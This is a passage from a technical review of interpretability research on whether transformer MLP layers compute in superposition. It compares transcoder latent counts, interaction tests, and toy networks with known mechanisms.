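To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoders' reconstruction error back as a constant and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors. This makes the outputs match exactly by construction, so to test whether the mechanisms match too, they perturbed the original and replacement models in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalisation factors causes much of the drift in the size of the effects.

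The trend with width is weak evidence against the view that the additional latents are functions the model computes but smaller dictionaries missed. If they were, we would expect a larger dictionary to respond to perturbations more like the model. The evidence is weak because a cross-layer transcoder has a different causal structure from the model in any case. For example, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into latents in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as easier to read but possibly unfaithful, if the model does strengthen the feature step by step.

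The Copenhagen example also matters for counting latents in per-layer transcoders, because a Copenhagen latent in a middle layer may represent an MLP layer that only enlarges an existing Copenhagen feature, which is a linear operation.

### Widths and live latents in public transcoders

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) released the collection, the successor to Gemma Scope, in December 2025. Every layer has transcoders with 16,384 and 262,144 latents, at target L0s of 10 and 100, and four layers of each model have more options. The training loss includes a penalty that grows as L0 moves away from its target, so researchers can choose L0 in advance, as they do width. Each MLP layer of Gemma 3 27B has 21,504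 neurons, so the transcoders with 16,384 latents are narrower than the layer and those with 262,144 are about 12 times as wide.

Shabalin and Piotrowski counted the live latents in several public transcoders, each for the layer two thirds of the way through its model. The three Gemma transcoders below come from Gemma Scope 2 and are the sparser of the versions they examined.

| Model | Neurons | Latents | Live latents | L0 | Latents per neuron | Live latents per neuron |
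|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 262,144 | 193,000 | 45 | 37.9 | 27.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 262,144 | 175,000 | 47 | 25.6 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 262,144 | 194,000 | 41 | 12.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9,728 | 164,000 | 153,000 | 35 | 16.9 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 131,072 | 127,000 | 53 | 9.1 | 8.9 |

In the Gemma 3 4B transcoder, a third of the latents never fired on the evaluation text. Excluding them lowers the ratio of latents to neurons from 25.6 to about 17, and counting each sign of a gated neuron as a separate unit lowers it further to 8.5. Even on this strictest count, all five transcoders have at least four live latents per unit.

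The number of live latents also depends on how the transcoder was trained. A second Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the same layer of Gemma 3 4B has the same width but an L0 of 154, and 200,000 of its latents are live. That is 25,000 more than in the first transcoder, and the difference comes from the sparsity setting. In the Gemma rows of the table, the number of neurons triples from the smallest model to the largest, but the number of live latents hardly changes. The ratio of live latents to neurons falls from 28 to 9 because Google trained dictionaries of the same width for all three models, so the drop is not a good reason to think that each neuron in the 27B model does a third as much computation.

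Llama 3.1 8B has a narrower public transcoder for the same layer, with 32,768 latents. Nearly all of them are live, and its L0 is 52, almost the same as the wider one's. An average live latent fires on about one token in 600 in the narrow transcoder and one in 2,400 in the wide one. We would see four times as many latents, each firing a quarter as often, if the wider transcoder had learned many rarer functions or if each latent had split into four.

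All these dictionaries leave some of the layer unexplained. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an FVU of 0.15 for a public skip transcoder on Llama 3.2 1B with 131,072 latents, 16 per neuron. The unexplained 15% may contain features that no latent covers, as Paulo and colleagues also mention. So the number of live latents could understate what the layer does, even if many of them are duplicates.

### The case for computation in superposition

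People who read these results as evidence of computation in superposition start from the observation that neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues name superposition as one likely reason for this.

In the wide transcoder for the Gemma 3 4B layer, 175,000 latents are live, more than we might expect if each neuron did one thing. In that case, the layer would do at most 20,480 things, counting signs separately, and a transcoder with 20,480 latents could give each its own latent. We might then expect most of the wide transcoder's remaining 240,000 or so latents to stay dead or repeat the others.

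The latents also make sense to people, although the training loss doesn't reward this. If the blind ratings of the Pythia-410M transcoder are representative, about 27,000 of its 32,768 latents respond to a recognisable pattern. The layer has 4,096 neurons, so there would still be more than six latents per neuron after removing every latent the rater doubted.

If MLP layers are compressed versions of larger, sparser networks, as Elhage and colleagues conjectured from toy models, then a wide, sparse network should be able to imitate an MLP layer with only tens of active latents per token, and the fit should improve as the network gets wider. This prediction could have failed, because a good imitation might have needed thousands of active latents, or the latents might have been as hard to label as neurons.

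Small sets of latents can account for particular behaviours. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small has to complete the second year so that it is later than the first, and an MLP layer near the end of the model is responsible for much of this behaviour. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the latents or neurons whose activations varied most across such prompts, and set the rest to zero. When they kept fewer than 24, the latents preserved more of the behaviour than the neurons did. Adding the 24th latent, which raised the probability of all years equally, made the transcoder much worse, and even the complete transcoder did not match the original layer.

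In another experiment, they picked a latent at random and tried to work out what it detected without seeing text that activated it. The latents that fed into it responded to semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets, so they guessed that it detected semicolons in citations. The texts that activated it most strongly confirmed the guess. This shows that the connections between latents carry usable information, at least within the replacement.

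### Which tests the observations meet

The argument from neurons rules out a layer in which every neuron does one thing, but not the case that Shi and colleagues describe, in which a layer has only as many features as neurons and spreads each feature over many neurons. Excluding that case requires counting the functions, and the only count available here is the number of live latents, which changes with the width and sparsity that the researchers choose.

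None of the results above tests whether the layer forms each feature nonlinearly. The latents of the SAE on the MLP input were about as easy to label, even though the layer plays no part in producing them. The 27,000 interpretable latents of Pythia-410M may therefore be mostly features already in the residual stream, sorted by how the layer's output varies with them.

Each interpretability score concerns a single dictionary, so the scores do not show whether a latent would recur in another training run either. Others can check this with Gemma Scope 2, which includes transcoders with several random seeds for one setting in a few layers. The scores also do not involve the layer's neurons, so a latent that copies one neuron could receive the same explanation and score as a latent that 26 neurons compute together.

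The perturbation experiments give partial support for the claim that the replacement responds to changes as the model does. A cosine similarity of 0.8 after one layer is much better than chance, but it comes from cross-layer transcoders with the error added back. It also measures the replacement as a whole, so it could be high even if a minority of the latents accounted for nearly all of the agreement.

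The evidence is strongest for the claim that the model uses the latents. Ameisen and colleagues calculated how strongly each latent should influence later ones, compared this with the effect of removing it, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The comparison covers latents that were active on the prompts they studied, a small fraction of dictionaries that contain millions. It also doesn't show whether a latent matches a whole function the layer computes or only part of one. For example, removing a latent for dates in citations would change the model's predictions on citations whether the layer has a detector for those dates alone or a single detector for all dates.

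## Features formed in the layer or passed through it

A transcoder latent may represent a feature that the MLP layer computed, or one that was already in the layer's input and passed through to its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, expresses the common view that transcoders track how features emerge between a layer's input and its output. This view needs to be tested for each latent, and four measurements on the original layer can provide much of the evidence.

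### A conjunction that the dictionary adds

Suppose a layer's input contains two features, "French" and "legal text". Each is 0 or 1, and their directions, d_F and d_L, are perpendicular unit vectors. The layer copies both features to its output. A transcoder with one latent per feature reproduces the output exactly, and both latents are active on French legal text.

A transcoder with three latents can be just as exact:

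- One latent adds up the input along d_F and d_L and has a threshold of 1.5. It is active only on French legal text, where its value is 2, and its decoder vector is (d_F + d_L)/2.
- Another subtracts the input along d_L from the input along d_F and has a threshold of 0.5. It is active only on French text that is not legal, and it writes d_F.
- The last does the reverse, for legal text that is not French.

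At most one latent is now active at a time, so sparsity pressure favours this version, as with the "red square" latent. With decoder vectors of length 1, the penalty on total activation for French legal text falls from 2 to 1.41.

The layer has no step that responds to the combination of French and legal text. Its output contains a sum, which is 2 when both features are present and 1 when only one is. The first of these latents uses its own threshold to turn that sum into a conjunction, so the label "French legal text" would fit every example. The month latents in the copying layer arose in the same way.

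The result is the same if the layer computes the two features itself. If one neuron detects French, another detects legal text, and the layer writes both features to its output, the transcoder still has three latents, one of them for French legal text. Many such features form far more pairs than there are features, and a wide dictionary can include latents for the common pairs.

### The interaction test

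Because the threshold belongs to the transcoder, the test has to use the output of the original layer. One measures how far that output extends along the latent's decoder direction in four cases: with both ingredients present, with each one alone, and with neither. The interaction is

both − first alone − second alone + neither

| What one measures | Both | French only | Legal only | Neither | Interaction |
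|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a layer that copies the features | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of a layer that also forms the conjunction | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Activation of the "French legal text" latent | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The interaction is zero for every affine layer (one that applies a matrix and adds a constant), because each ingredient then changes the output by the same amount whether or not the other is present. The layer in the middle row could have an extra neuron that computes ReLU(F + L − 1) and writes along the same direction. That layer formed 1 of the 3 units in the reading and passed on the other 2, so a latent can be partly formed in the layer and partly passed through it. The latent's activation can't be used for the test because, as the bottom row shows, it gives a large interaction even when the layer only copies.

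An earlier layer may already have formed the conjunction. If the readings at this layer's input are 3 for "both", 1 for each single case and 0 for "neither", the input has an interaction of 1. A layer that merely doubles these readings outputs 6, 2, 2 and 0, an interaction of 2, even though it did not form the conjunction. Subtracting the input's interaction would still leave 1. A cleaner method is to construct the input for "both" by adding the inputs for the two single cases and subtracting the input for "neither". The constructed input has no interaction, so any interaction in the output comes from the layer. However, the constructed vector may be unlike anything the layer receives on real text.

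Transformers also rescale the residual vector before it enters the MLP layer, by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Suppose the vector contains a third, constant component of length 1 and the model rescales the total to length 1. A layer that only copies its input then gives readings of 1.155, 0.707, 0.707 and 0 in the four cases, an interaction of −0.259 that no neuron produced. Using the same scale factor in all four cases removes this interaction.

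The test detects combinations of features, so it misses nonlinear functions of a single feature. A layer that computes |x₁| + |x₂| has zero interaction between x₁ and x₂, although it computes two nonlinear functions. The test also doesn't measure how many functions the layer computes. If ten latents point in nearly the same direction, one neuron that computes a single conjunction can give all ten a positive result.

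### Interactions measured on neurons

No published study appears to have run this test on transcoder latents. The closest work is on neurons. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays when the name is two tokens long. The model needs a conjunction of first name and surname, because the fact that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan played basketball is no reason to think that a Michael Duncan did. The researchers reduced the relevant part of the model to five MLP layers, numbered 2 to 6, whose input is the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. The interaction between the two names is therefore zero by construction at the input to layer 2.

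If a layer only passed on this sum, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same total as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. For most of the five layers, the outputs were 60% to 70% of the way from this equality to having no additive structure, so these layers do much more than pass the names through. But the Google DeepMind team expects that even a layer with random weights would break additive structure fairly well, so an interaction between the names isn't enough to show that training put a useful feature in the layer.

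The team also applied the four-way comparison, which they call the non-linear excess, to individual neurons that act directly on the attention head that extracts the sport. In the median neuron, about 23% of the excess arose in the neuron's own activation function, so most of the conjunction had usually formed in earlier layers. A transcoder latent that copied such a neuron would look like a detector for certain names, although its layer had produced less than a quarter of the excess. The team warns against relying too heavily on this result, because it rests on differences of differences and on many subjective choices.

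One neuron in layer 5 shows how the two roles can mix. It is more active on baseball players than on other athletes, and its input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456, so it seems to partly amplify a baseball signal that is already there. When the team removed the component of its input weights that could pick up this signal, the neuron's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random baseball player above a random other athlete) fell only from 88.7% to 83%. The neuron therefore does more than amplify the existing signal.

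*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a similar-sounding measure for crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries that cover several layers at once. The measure is based on the feature that contributes most to each neuron's input, and uses the size of the other features' contributions to bound the error from ignoring them. It reflects how much features overlap at a neuron, so it can be large even when the neuron only adds their contributions, in which case the four-way interaction is zero.

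### What a skip path absorbs

If many latents only pass features on, giving the transcoder a separate route for that job should relieve them of it. The skip transcoders that Paulo and colleagues trained have such a route:

y ≈ W_dec z + W_skip x + b

W_skip is a full matrix that acts on every token without counting towards L0. In the copying layer, W_skip could equal the identity matrix, and the transcoder would then need no latents.

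The argument for the extra path, W_skip, is that it can have a higher rank, meaning it can carry more independent directions. With 32 active latents, a plain transcoder's local linear map has rank at most 32, so it can't faithfully copy its input from the 768-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-160M, whereas W_skip can have rank 768.

On Pythia-160M, the path cut the increase in prediction loss by 41% with 32 active latents and by 60% with 64. The 41% figure is more reliable, because the plain transcoder performed oddly badly with 64. Paulo and colleagues believe that the path frees the latents from "the redundant work of translating the linear map", but they left analysis of the path to future work. The interpretability scores don't show which latents the path made redundant.

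The 41% can't be read as the share of the layer that is pass-through, because an affine map can also approximate part of a real conjunction. Suppose the layer computes the AND of two independent features, each present half the time. The best affine fit is ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼, which explains two thirds of the variance. If each feature is present with probability p, the fit explains 2p/(1 + p) of the variance, which is about 2% for features present on 1% of tokens. A skip path therefore explains much of the variance in conjunctions of common features and very little in conjunctions of rare ones. In either case, it contributes nothing to the interaction between the features, because it is affine.

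Some of what the skip path absorbs may not affect the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a replacement from the layer's own neurons, keeping only the largest activations and passing the result through a trained linear map. Adding a skip path brought the replacement's FVU closer to that of the transcoders but did not improve the replacement KL. So an affine map of the input can supply some of the output variance that transcoders capture, but later layers seem to make little use of that part. The improvement in loss that Paulo and colleagues measured suggests that a plain transcoder, which is not built from the layer's neurons, also misses affine structure that later layers do use.

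### Sparse connections between input and output features

To run the interaction test, one has to know a latent's ingredients, and a transcoder doesn't list them. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two SAEs together, one on the MLP layer's input and one on its output, and then asked which input latents each output latent depends on. Their loss is

error on x + error on y + (λ/k²) Σ |J|

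where J contains the derivative of each output latent with respect to each input latent, passing through the real MLP layer. Both SAEs keep the k = 32 largest latents per token, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 of these derivatives can be nonzero. The last term pushes most of them towards zero.

For a suitable λ, far fewer derivatives were large than with ordinary SAEs, while reconstruction was only slightly worse and the latents were about as easy to label. The derivatives were also much sparser in trained models than in the same models with re-initialised weights, so training gives the layer some structure that links few inputs to few outputs. That structure could still be copying. If a layer passed its input through unchanged, each output latent could depend only on the matching latent in the input dictionary, which is the sparsest possible pattern of connections.

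Farnik and colleagues also varied one input latent at a time, with the others fixed, and looked at how an active output latent responded. In a sample of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were JumpReLU-shaped (flat up to a threshold, then a jump to a straight line), and 2% were neither. When they subtracted 1 from an input latent, whose median value is 2.5, the derivative predicted the change in the output latent for 97.7% of pairs.

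The curves cannot rule out conjunctions, although they look like strong support for the view that MLP layers mostly pass features on. For example, if x₂ is held at 1, the output of the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is x₁ as x₁ rises from zero, which is a straight line. Varying x₂ with x₁ held at 1 also gives a straight line, yet the interaction between the two inputs is 1. An exact product x₁x₂, which is roughly what a strongly active gated neuron computes, behaves the same way. The sample only includes pairs in which both latents are active, so it leaves out the cases where one latent is inactive and the AND neuron's output would be flat.

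Training with the Jacobian penalty also made straight lines noticeably more common. The curves reflect the output SAE keeping only its 32 largest latents, so some of the jumps may come from the SAE rather than the layer. The experiments cover only Pythia models, whose MLPs have no gates.

Still, the method makes the interaction test possible. If an output latent depends on two input latents, removing neither, either one, or both from the reconstructed input gives four inputs with no interaction between the two latents. One can then run the real layer on each and record its output.

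### Two-word phrases

Phrases such as "social security" are probably the best place to look for computation in superposition. The phrase means something that neither word means alone, so a conjunction of the two words is useful to the model. There are far more common phrases than neurons. The constructions from theory become less efficient when many features are active at once, but only one two-token phrase can end at any given token, so phrase features add little interference, although other features may be active at the same token.

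An MLP layer can detect the phrase "social security" only after attention has brought information about "social" to the position of "security". In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP in each layer run in parallel, so the first MLP layer depends only on the current token, and phrase detection cannot start before the second MLP layer.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for neurons in these models that respond to 21 compound words. They trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers restricted to a few neurons, to distinguish each phrase from text containing only one of its words. Many single neurons did this almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text the same neurons also fired on a large variety of unrelated phrases. For "social security", they found three neurons in one early layer that responded to the phrase and mostly stayed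 quiet when only one of the words was present. Each also fired on other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed.

This is better evidence that the layer forms a feature than a transcoder latent would be, because a neuron's threshold is part of the model. Firing on the phrase but not on either word is a positive interaction, at least at the neuron's output, and superposition predicts that unrelated phrases will share neurons. But the neurons' inputs may already have contained part of the conjunction. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that good classification from several neurons can reflect composition, where a feature is the overlap of several independent ones. For example, three neurons that detect "living", "female" and "plays soccer" could together identify a living female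 soccer player. 21 phrases are also too few to show that a layer computes more functions than it has neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 phrases on newer models. In their wider probing experiments, neurons did at least as well as transcoder latents on general concepts, but phrases were the exception. They chose pairs of words that occur together much more often than by chance, such as "prime factors", and collected 1,600 examples of each phrase and 1,600 in which one of the words was missing. They then looked in the first six layers for the units that best separated the two groups. They also took the best single unit for each phrase and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. The AUC ranges below cover the six layers.

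| Model and units | AUC, one unit | AUC, eight units | Top example contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma Scope 2 transcoder | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Matryoshka transcoder | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |

A plain TopK transcoder on Qwen 3 4B had an AUC similar to the Matryoshka one, but its top example contained the phrase for only 2.6% of phrases, compared with 21.7% for the Matryoshka transcoder. The two have the same width and number of active latents, but the Matryoshka objective also trains shortened versions of the dictionary to reconstruct the output by themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the gap more to the training method than to the quality of the features. The 75.6% for Gemma may also be due in large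 part to how Google trained that transcoder.

The AUC doesn't show whether the layer formed the phrase feature either. A layer that only adds up the words' contributions can give a reading of 2 for the phrase and 1 for each word alone, and a probe with a cut-off at 1.5 separates these perfectly. An AUC of 0.99 is therefore compatible with an interaction of zero.

The near-zero figures for neurons are also ambiguous. If each neuron helped to detect a hundred phrases, its single strongest example would rarely contain the one in question, so we would expect a low rate under superposition. But we would also expect a low rate if the layer didn't form phrases at all. Results from a mixture-of-experts model offer a hint in favour of superposition. Gemma 4 26B A4B has about 92,000 neurons per layer, nine times as many as Gemma 3 4B. Most of them are divided among 128 groups, of which 8 run on each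 token. For neurons in these groups, the top example contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases. We might expect this if models compute phrases and give them dedicated neurons when there are enough neurons available. However, each of these neurons runs only on the tokens sent to its group, so the routing may account for some of the selectivity.

Even if the result is accepted as reported, 75.6% of 1,500 phrases is 1,134 latents, spread over six layers with 10,240 neurons each. Finding more latents than neurons would require testing phrases much further down the list, which includes 11,614 that met the frequency requirement in a sample of a billion tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain how far the original model represents these features.

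Their examples already include the phrase and each word without the other, so the interaction test would need only texts with neither word and a reading of the MLP layer's output along each latent's decoder direction. If most of the 1,134 readings looked like 2 for the phrase, 1 for each word alone and 0 for neither, the phrase latents would be sums that the transcoder thresholds. If the phrase gave 3 instead, the conjunctions would be present in the layer's output, and the constructed inputs described above would show how much of each one the layer had formed itself.

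## Experiments on networks whose mechanism is known

No one has a list of the functions a Gemma layer computes, so researchers can't check a transcoder's latents against one. For small networks, they can make such a list by setting the weights by hand or by working out the mechanism after training. They can then test whether training ever leads a layer to compute more functions than it has neurons, and whether a transcoder trained on a layer finds the functions the layer computes.

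### One hundred ReLUs from fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) designed a task called compressed computation. A network with 50 ReLU neurons receives 100 numbers, most of them zero, and has to output the ReLU of each. If every function needs its own neuron, the network can at best compute 50 of the ReLUs and ignore the other 50. Their trained network had a lower loss than this strategy would give, which looked like computation in superposition.

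*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traces the gain to a side effect of the design. The network stores the 100 inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and a residual connection carries the stream past the neurons to the output. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so each output picks up a little of every other active input. This is equivalent to changing the task from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs. The neurons can lower the loss by helping to produce the Mx term, which is linear. When Bhagat and colleagues separated the two terms, the gain grew with the size of M and disappeared without M. The network was therefore probably not computing in superposition, even though it had twice as many outputs as neurons and a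 lower loss than 50 dedicated neurons could reach.

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, so that any large gain had to come from sharing neurons. Each input was nonzero 2% of the time, so two were active on average. Trained on the usual squared error, the network still computed half of the ReLUs and ignored the rest. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error instead.

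Raising errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them gives large errors much more weight. Suppose a network can either have an error of 0.5 on half of its outputs and none on the other half, or an error of 0.4 on every output. The mean squared error is 0.125 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, so training on squared error favours ignoring half of the functions. The mean fourth power is 0.031 in the first case and 0.026 in the second, so training on the fourth power favours the second case.

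The trained network accordingly computed all 100 ReLUs about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the error across features by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half of the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the five higher powers they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

### How the fifty neurons share the work

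Most input weights are about −0.02, and the rest are about 0.34. The neurons with the larger weight for a given input form its codeword. Each codeword has 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

If one input is 1 and the others are 0, the neurons in that input's codeword have an activation of about 0.34, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. If the input is −1 instead, the codeword neurons are off and the others have an activation of only 0.02, so the output is close to the correct value of 0. The output weights are almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights (the matrix that comes closest to undoing them), with a cosine similarity of 0.996. Because codewords overlap little, each output is in effect read from the neurons in its own codeword.

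Overlap between codewords still causes errors. Each of the five or six neurons in a codeword also serves about ten other features, so one active input leaks into the outputs of up to 54 others. The network reduces this leakage by making all its outputs too small. When a single input is positive, its output rises with slope about 0.81 instead of 1.

To check that codewords identify features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took one input's activations on its codeword neurons and placed them on another input's codeword neurons. They did this for every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, and the largest output always belonged to the input whose codeword neurons received the activations. So the decoder identifies a feature by which neurons are active, and the exact sizes of their activations matter little.

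They also replaced all the weights with three numbers, one for connections inside the codewords, one for those outside, and one for the scale of the pseudoinverse. The table gives each network's loss as a multiple of the trained network's.

| Network | Loss (fourth power) relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Three numbers, with the trained codewords | 1.13 |
| Three numbers, with the best hand-designed codewords | 1.12 |
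| 50 exact ReLUs, a constant offset for the other 50 | about 26 |
| 50 exact ReLUs, the other 50 ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

Hand-designed codewords do as well as the learned ones if their overlaps are small. The task therefore determines which functions the network computes but leaves a lot of freedom in which neurons compute them. The learned codewords are a trained counterpart of the random subsets of neurons in Hänni and colleagues' proofs, although those proofs are about ANDs and this network computes ReLUs.

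The result shows that gradient descent can find computation in superposition, but under conditions that differ from a language model's. The network computes two functions per neuron, while the wide transcoder for Gemma 3 4B has 17 live latents per neuron. The network has two features active at a time, while transcoders have tens. Each input has its own coordinate or a direction nearly perpendicular to the others in a large space. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim squeezed the 100 inputs into 50 dimensions, the evenness ratio rose from 0.03 to 0.20, which they interpreted as weaker evidence of superposition. A network with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and 500 dimensions had a ratio of 0.06, but they did not check whether it used codewords.

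A similar mechanism appeared on a different task in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026), where a small ReLU network has to indicate which few of its many inputs are active, regardless of their magnitude. A Bloom filter stores a set by assigning each item a few positions in a row of bits and switching those bits on. The trained network seems to do much the same with its neurons, although Gibson does not have a complete explanation. Neurons can also be shared densely. *Compressed Computation* trained a network with a narrow hidden layer to compute the AND of every pair of inputs and found dense circuits, unlike the sparse ones in the theoretical constructions. If language models share neurons densely, we could not identify a correct transcoder latent by checking whether it matches a handful of neurons.

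### A latent for a repeated data point

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) studies an absolute-value layer without superposition. The layer has two dedicated neurons per coordinate, the same circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in their six-neuron network. A transcoder trained on this layer learns the same two functions per coordinate, with one latent for each, provided that the sparsity penalty levels off for large activations so that it roughly counts active latents. With an ordinary L1 penalty, the transcoder uses its spare latents for duplicates.

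Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear over and over in the training data. The transcoder grew a new latent with the form

y += p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the dot product p·x is 3 when the input is p, so the latent's value is 1 and it writes the correct output, (1, 1, 1, 0, …). If only one of the three coordinates is 1, the dot product is 1 and the latent is off. The transcoder now needs one active latent for p instead of three.

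This saving requires the three ordinary latents to stay off when the input is p, and Olah found that their directions had rotated to achieve this. For example, a latent could compute ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃), which still gives x₁ if the other coordinates are zero and gives 0 for p. But if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₃ is 0, it gives ½ instead of 1. The transcoder therefore makes errors on rarer inputs in exchange for sparsity on the common one.

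Latents that memorise a data point form only if that point recurs in the transcoder's training set and the penalty rewards sparsity. Olah varied both and found that their product determined how much the transcoder memorised.

This is the same failure as in the example of the twelve months, except that here ordinary training produced it. Each repeated point can add a latent beyond the number of neurons, although the layer treats the three coordinates independently. The training text for a real transcoder contains many repeated passages, such as software licences and website boilerplate, so many of its latents could arise this way. Other latents for repeated passages may be correct because, as Olah points out, language models very likely memorise some data points. The interaction test can separate the two cases. The absolute-value layer's output for p is exactly the sum of its outputs for the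 three coordinates taken one at a time, so the interaction is zero.

### Matching the Jacobian

Olah proposes removing these latents by training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. When the input is p, each of the layer's first three outputs depends only on its own input, so that block of the Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The memorising latent makes each of these outputs depend on all three inputs, which gives a block of nine ones. The cosine similarity between the two blocks is 0.58, although the layer and the transcoder have identical outputs at p.

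The extra term in the loss is the squared difference between the two Jacobians, ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖². Computing full Jacobians at every step would be very expensive, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector v and compares the results:

K ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

With a suitable constant K, this equals the full squared difference when averaged over many random vectors. In the toy problem, the new term removed the memorising latent, but the latents for the three coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

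The remedy can fail because a transcoder can improve its Jacobian without improving its mechanism. It can do this with latents that have large weights and very negative biases. Such a latent is barely active, so it adds little to an L1 penalty, but it has a large derivative whenever it is on. The levelling penalty makes this harder.

The larger difficulty arises if the layer does compute in superposition. Suppose a feature uses ten neurons, each also used by other features. While the feature is active, all ten neurons are on, so a small change in any of those other features also changes the output. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the active feature and nine small ones from the effects of the other features. A faithful transcoder shouldn't reproduce the small ones.

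The 50-neuron network gives an idea of how large the blur can be. Take a simplified version with exactly five neurons per codeword and ten codewords per neuron, where every connection inside a codeword has weight 1, every other connection has weight 0, and the output weights equal the input weights. If only feature j is active, five neurons are on, and each contributes a ten-by-ten block of ones to the Jacobian. The five blocks overlap at the entry for j, which is 5, and if the neurons share no other feature, there are 495 other entries equal to 1. A latent that reads and writes only feature j has a single nonzero entry. Its cosine similarity with the layer's Jacobian is

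5 / √(25 + 495) ≈ 0.22

If the latent also writes the leakage into the other outputs, as training on the layer's output would encourage, the similarity rises to 0.37. A transcoder with exactly one latent for each function the layer computes would therefore score badly. This makes a low Jacobian alignment on a language model harder to interpret than a high one, because it could mean either that the latents are artifacts or that the layer computes in superposition.

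Olah describes these results as very preliminary.

### Two steps that become one

Cross-layer transcoders can fail in another way, because their latents also write to later layers. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a network with two MLP layers that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. XOR is true if its inputs differ. Four neurons in the lower layer each detect one way for a pair to differ; for example, ReLU(a − b − 1) is 1 when a = 1 and b = −1. One neuron in the upper layer adds the four results and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

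The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly with no active latents at the upper layer and eight at the lower layer. Those eight wrote the final answer directly, and four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true. The transcoder omits the upper neuron's step, which the network needs to produce the answer. Transcoders trained on each layer separately did recover the step.

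The usual penalty encourages this. For each active latent, it grows with the length of all the latent's decoder vectors joined into one. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the joined vector has length √2, or about 1.41. Two separate latents, one per layer, would have a total length of 2.

The example is small enough to favour the shortcut. It has only 16 possible inputs, and the transcoder had 32 latents per layer, enough for a lookup table, which may not be feasible for a language model. Lange and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence from real models. On GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active latents in the lowest layer as in later ones, an imbalance that per-layer transcoders did not show. When they studied how Gemma 2 2B completes a standard software licence, the per-layer transcoders had latents for lists of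 present-tense verbs, which also responded to verb lists in unrelated text. They found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit looked like pure memorisation. The true mechanism is unknown, so the cross-layer version could be the correct one.

For the question of width, the toy network is another case in which live latents outnumber neurons, eight to five, without any superposition.

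### A language model with known neurons

The networks discussed so far are tiny and process numbers instead of text. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories, with MLP layers in the form of a transcoder. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, 32 per residual dimension, and keeps only the 8 largest activations on each token. On an automated interpretability test where guessing scores 0.5, the neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with a similar loss. Since the layer's output is always a sum of eight known vectors, one can check directly whether a dictionary finds them.

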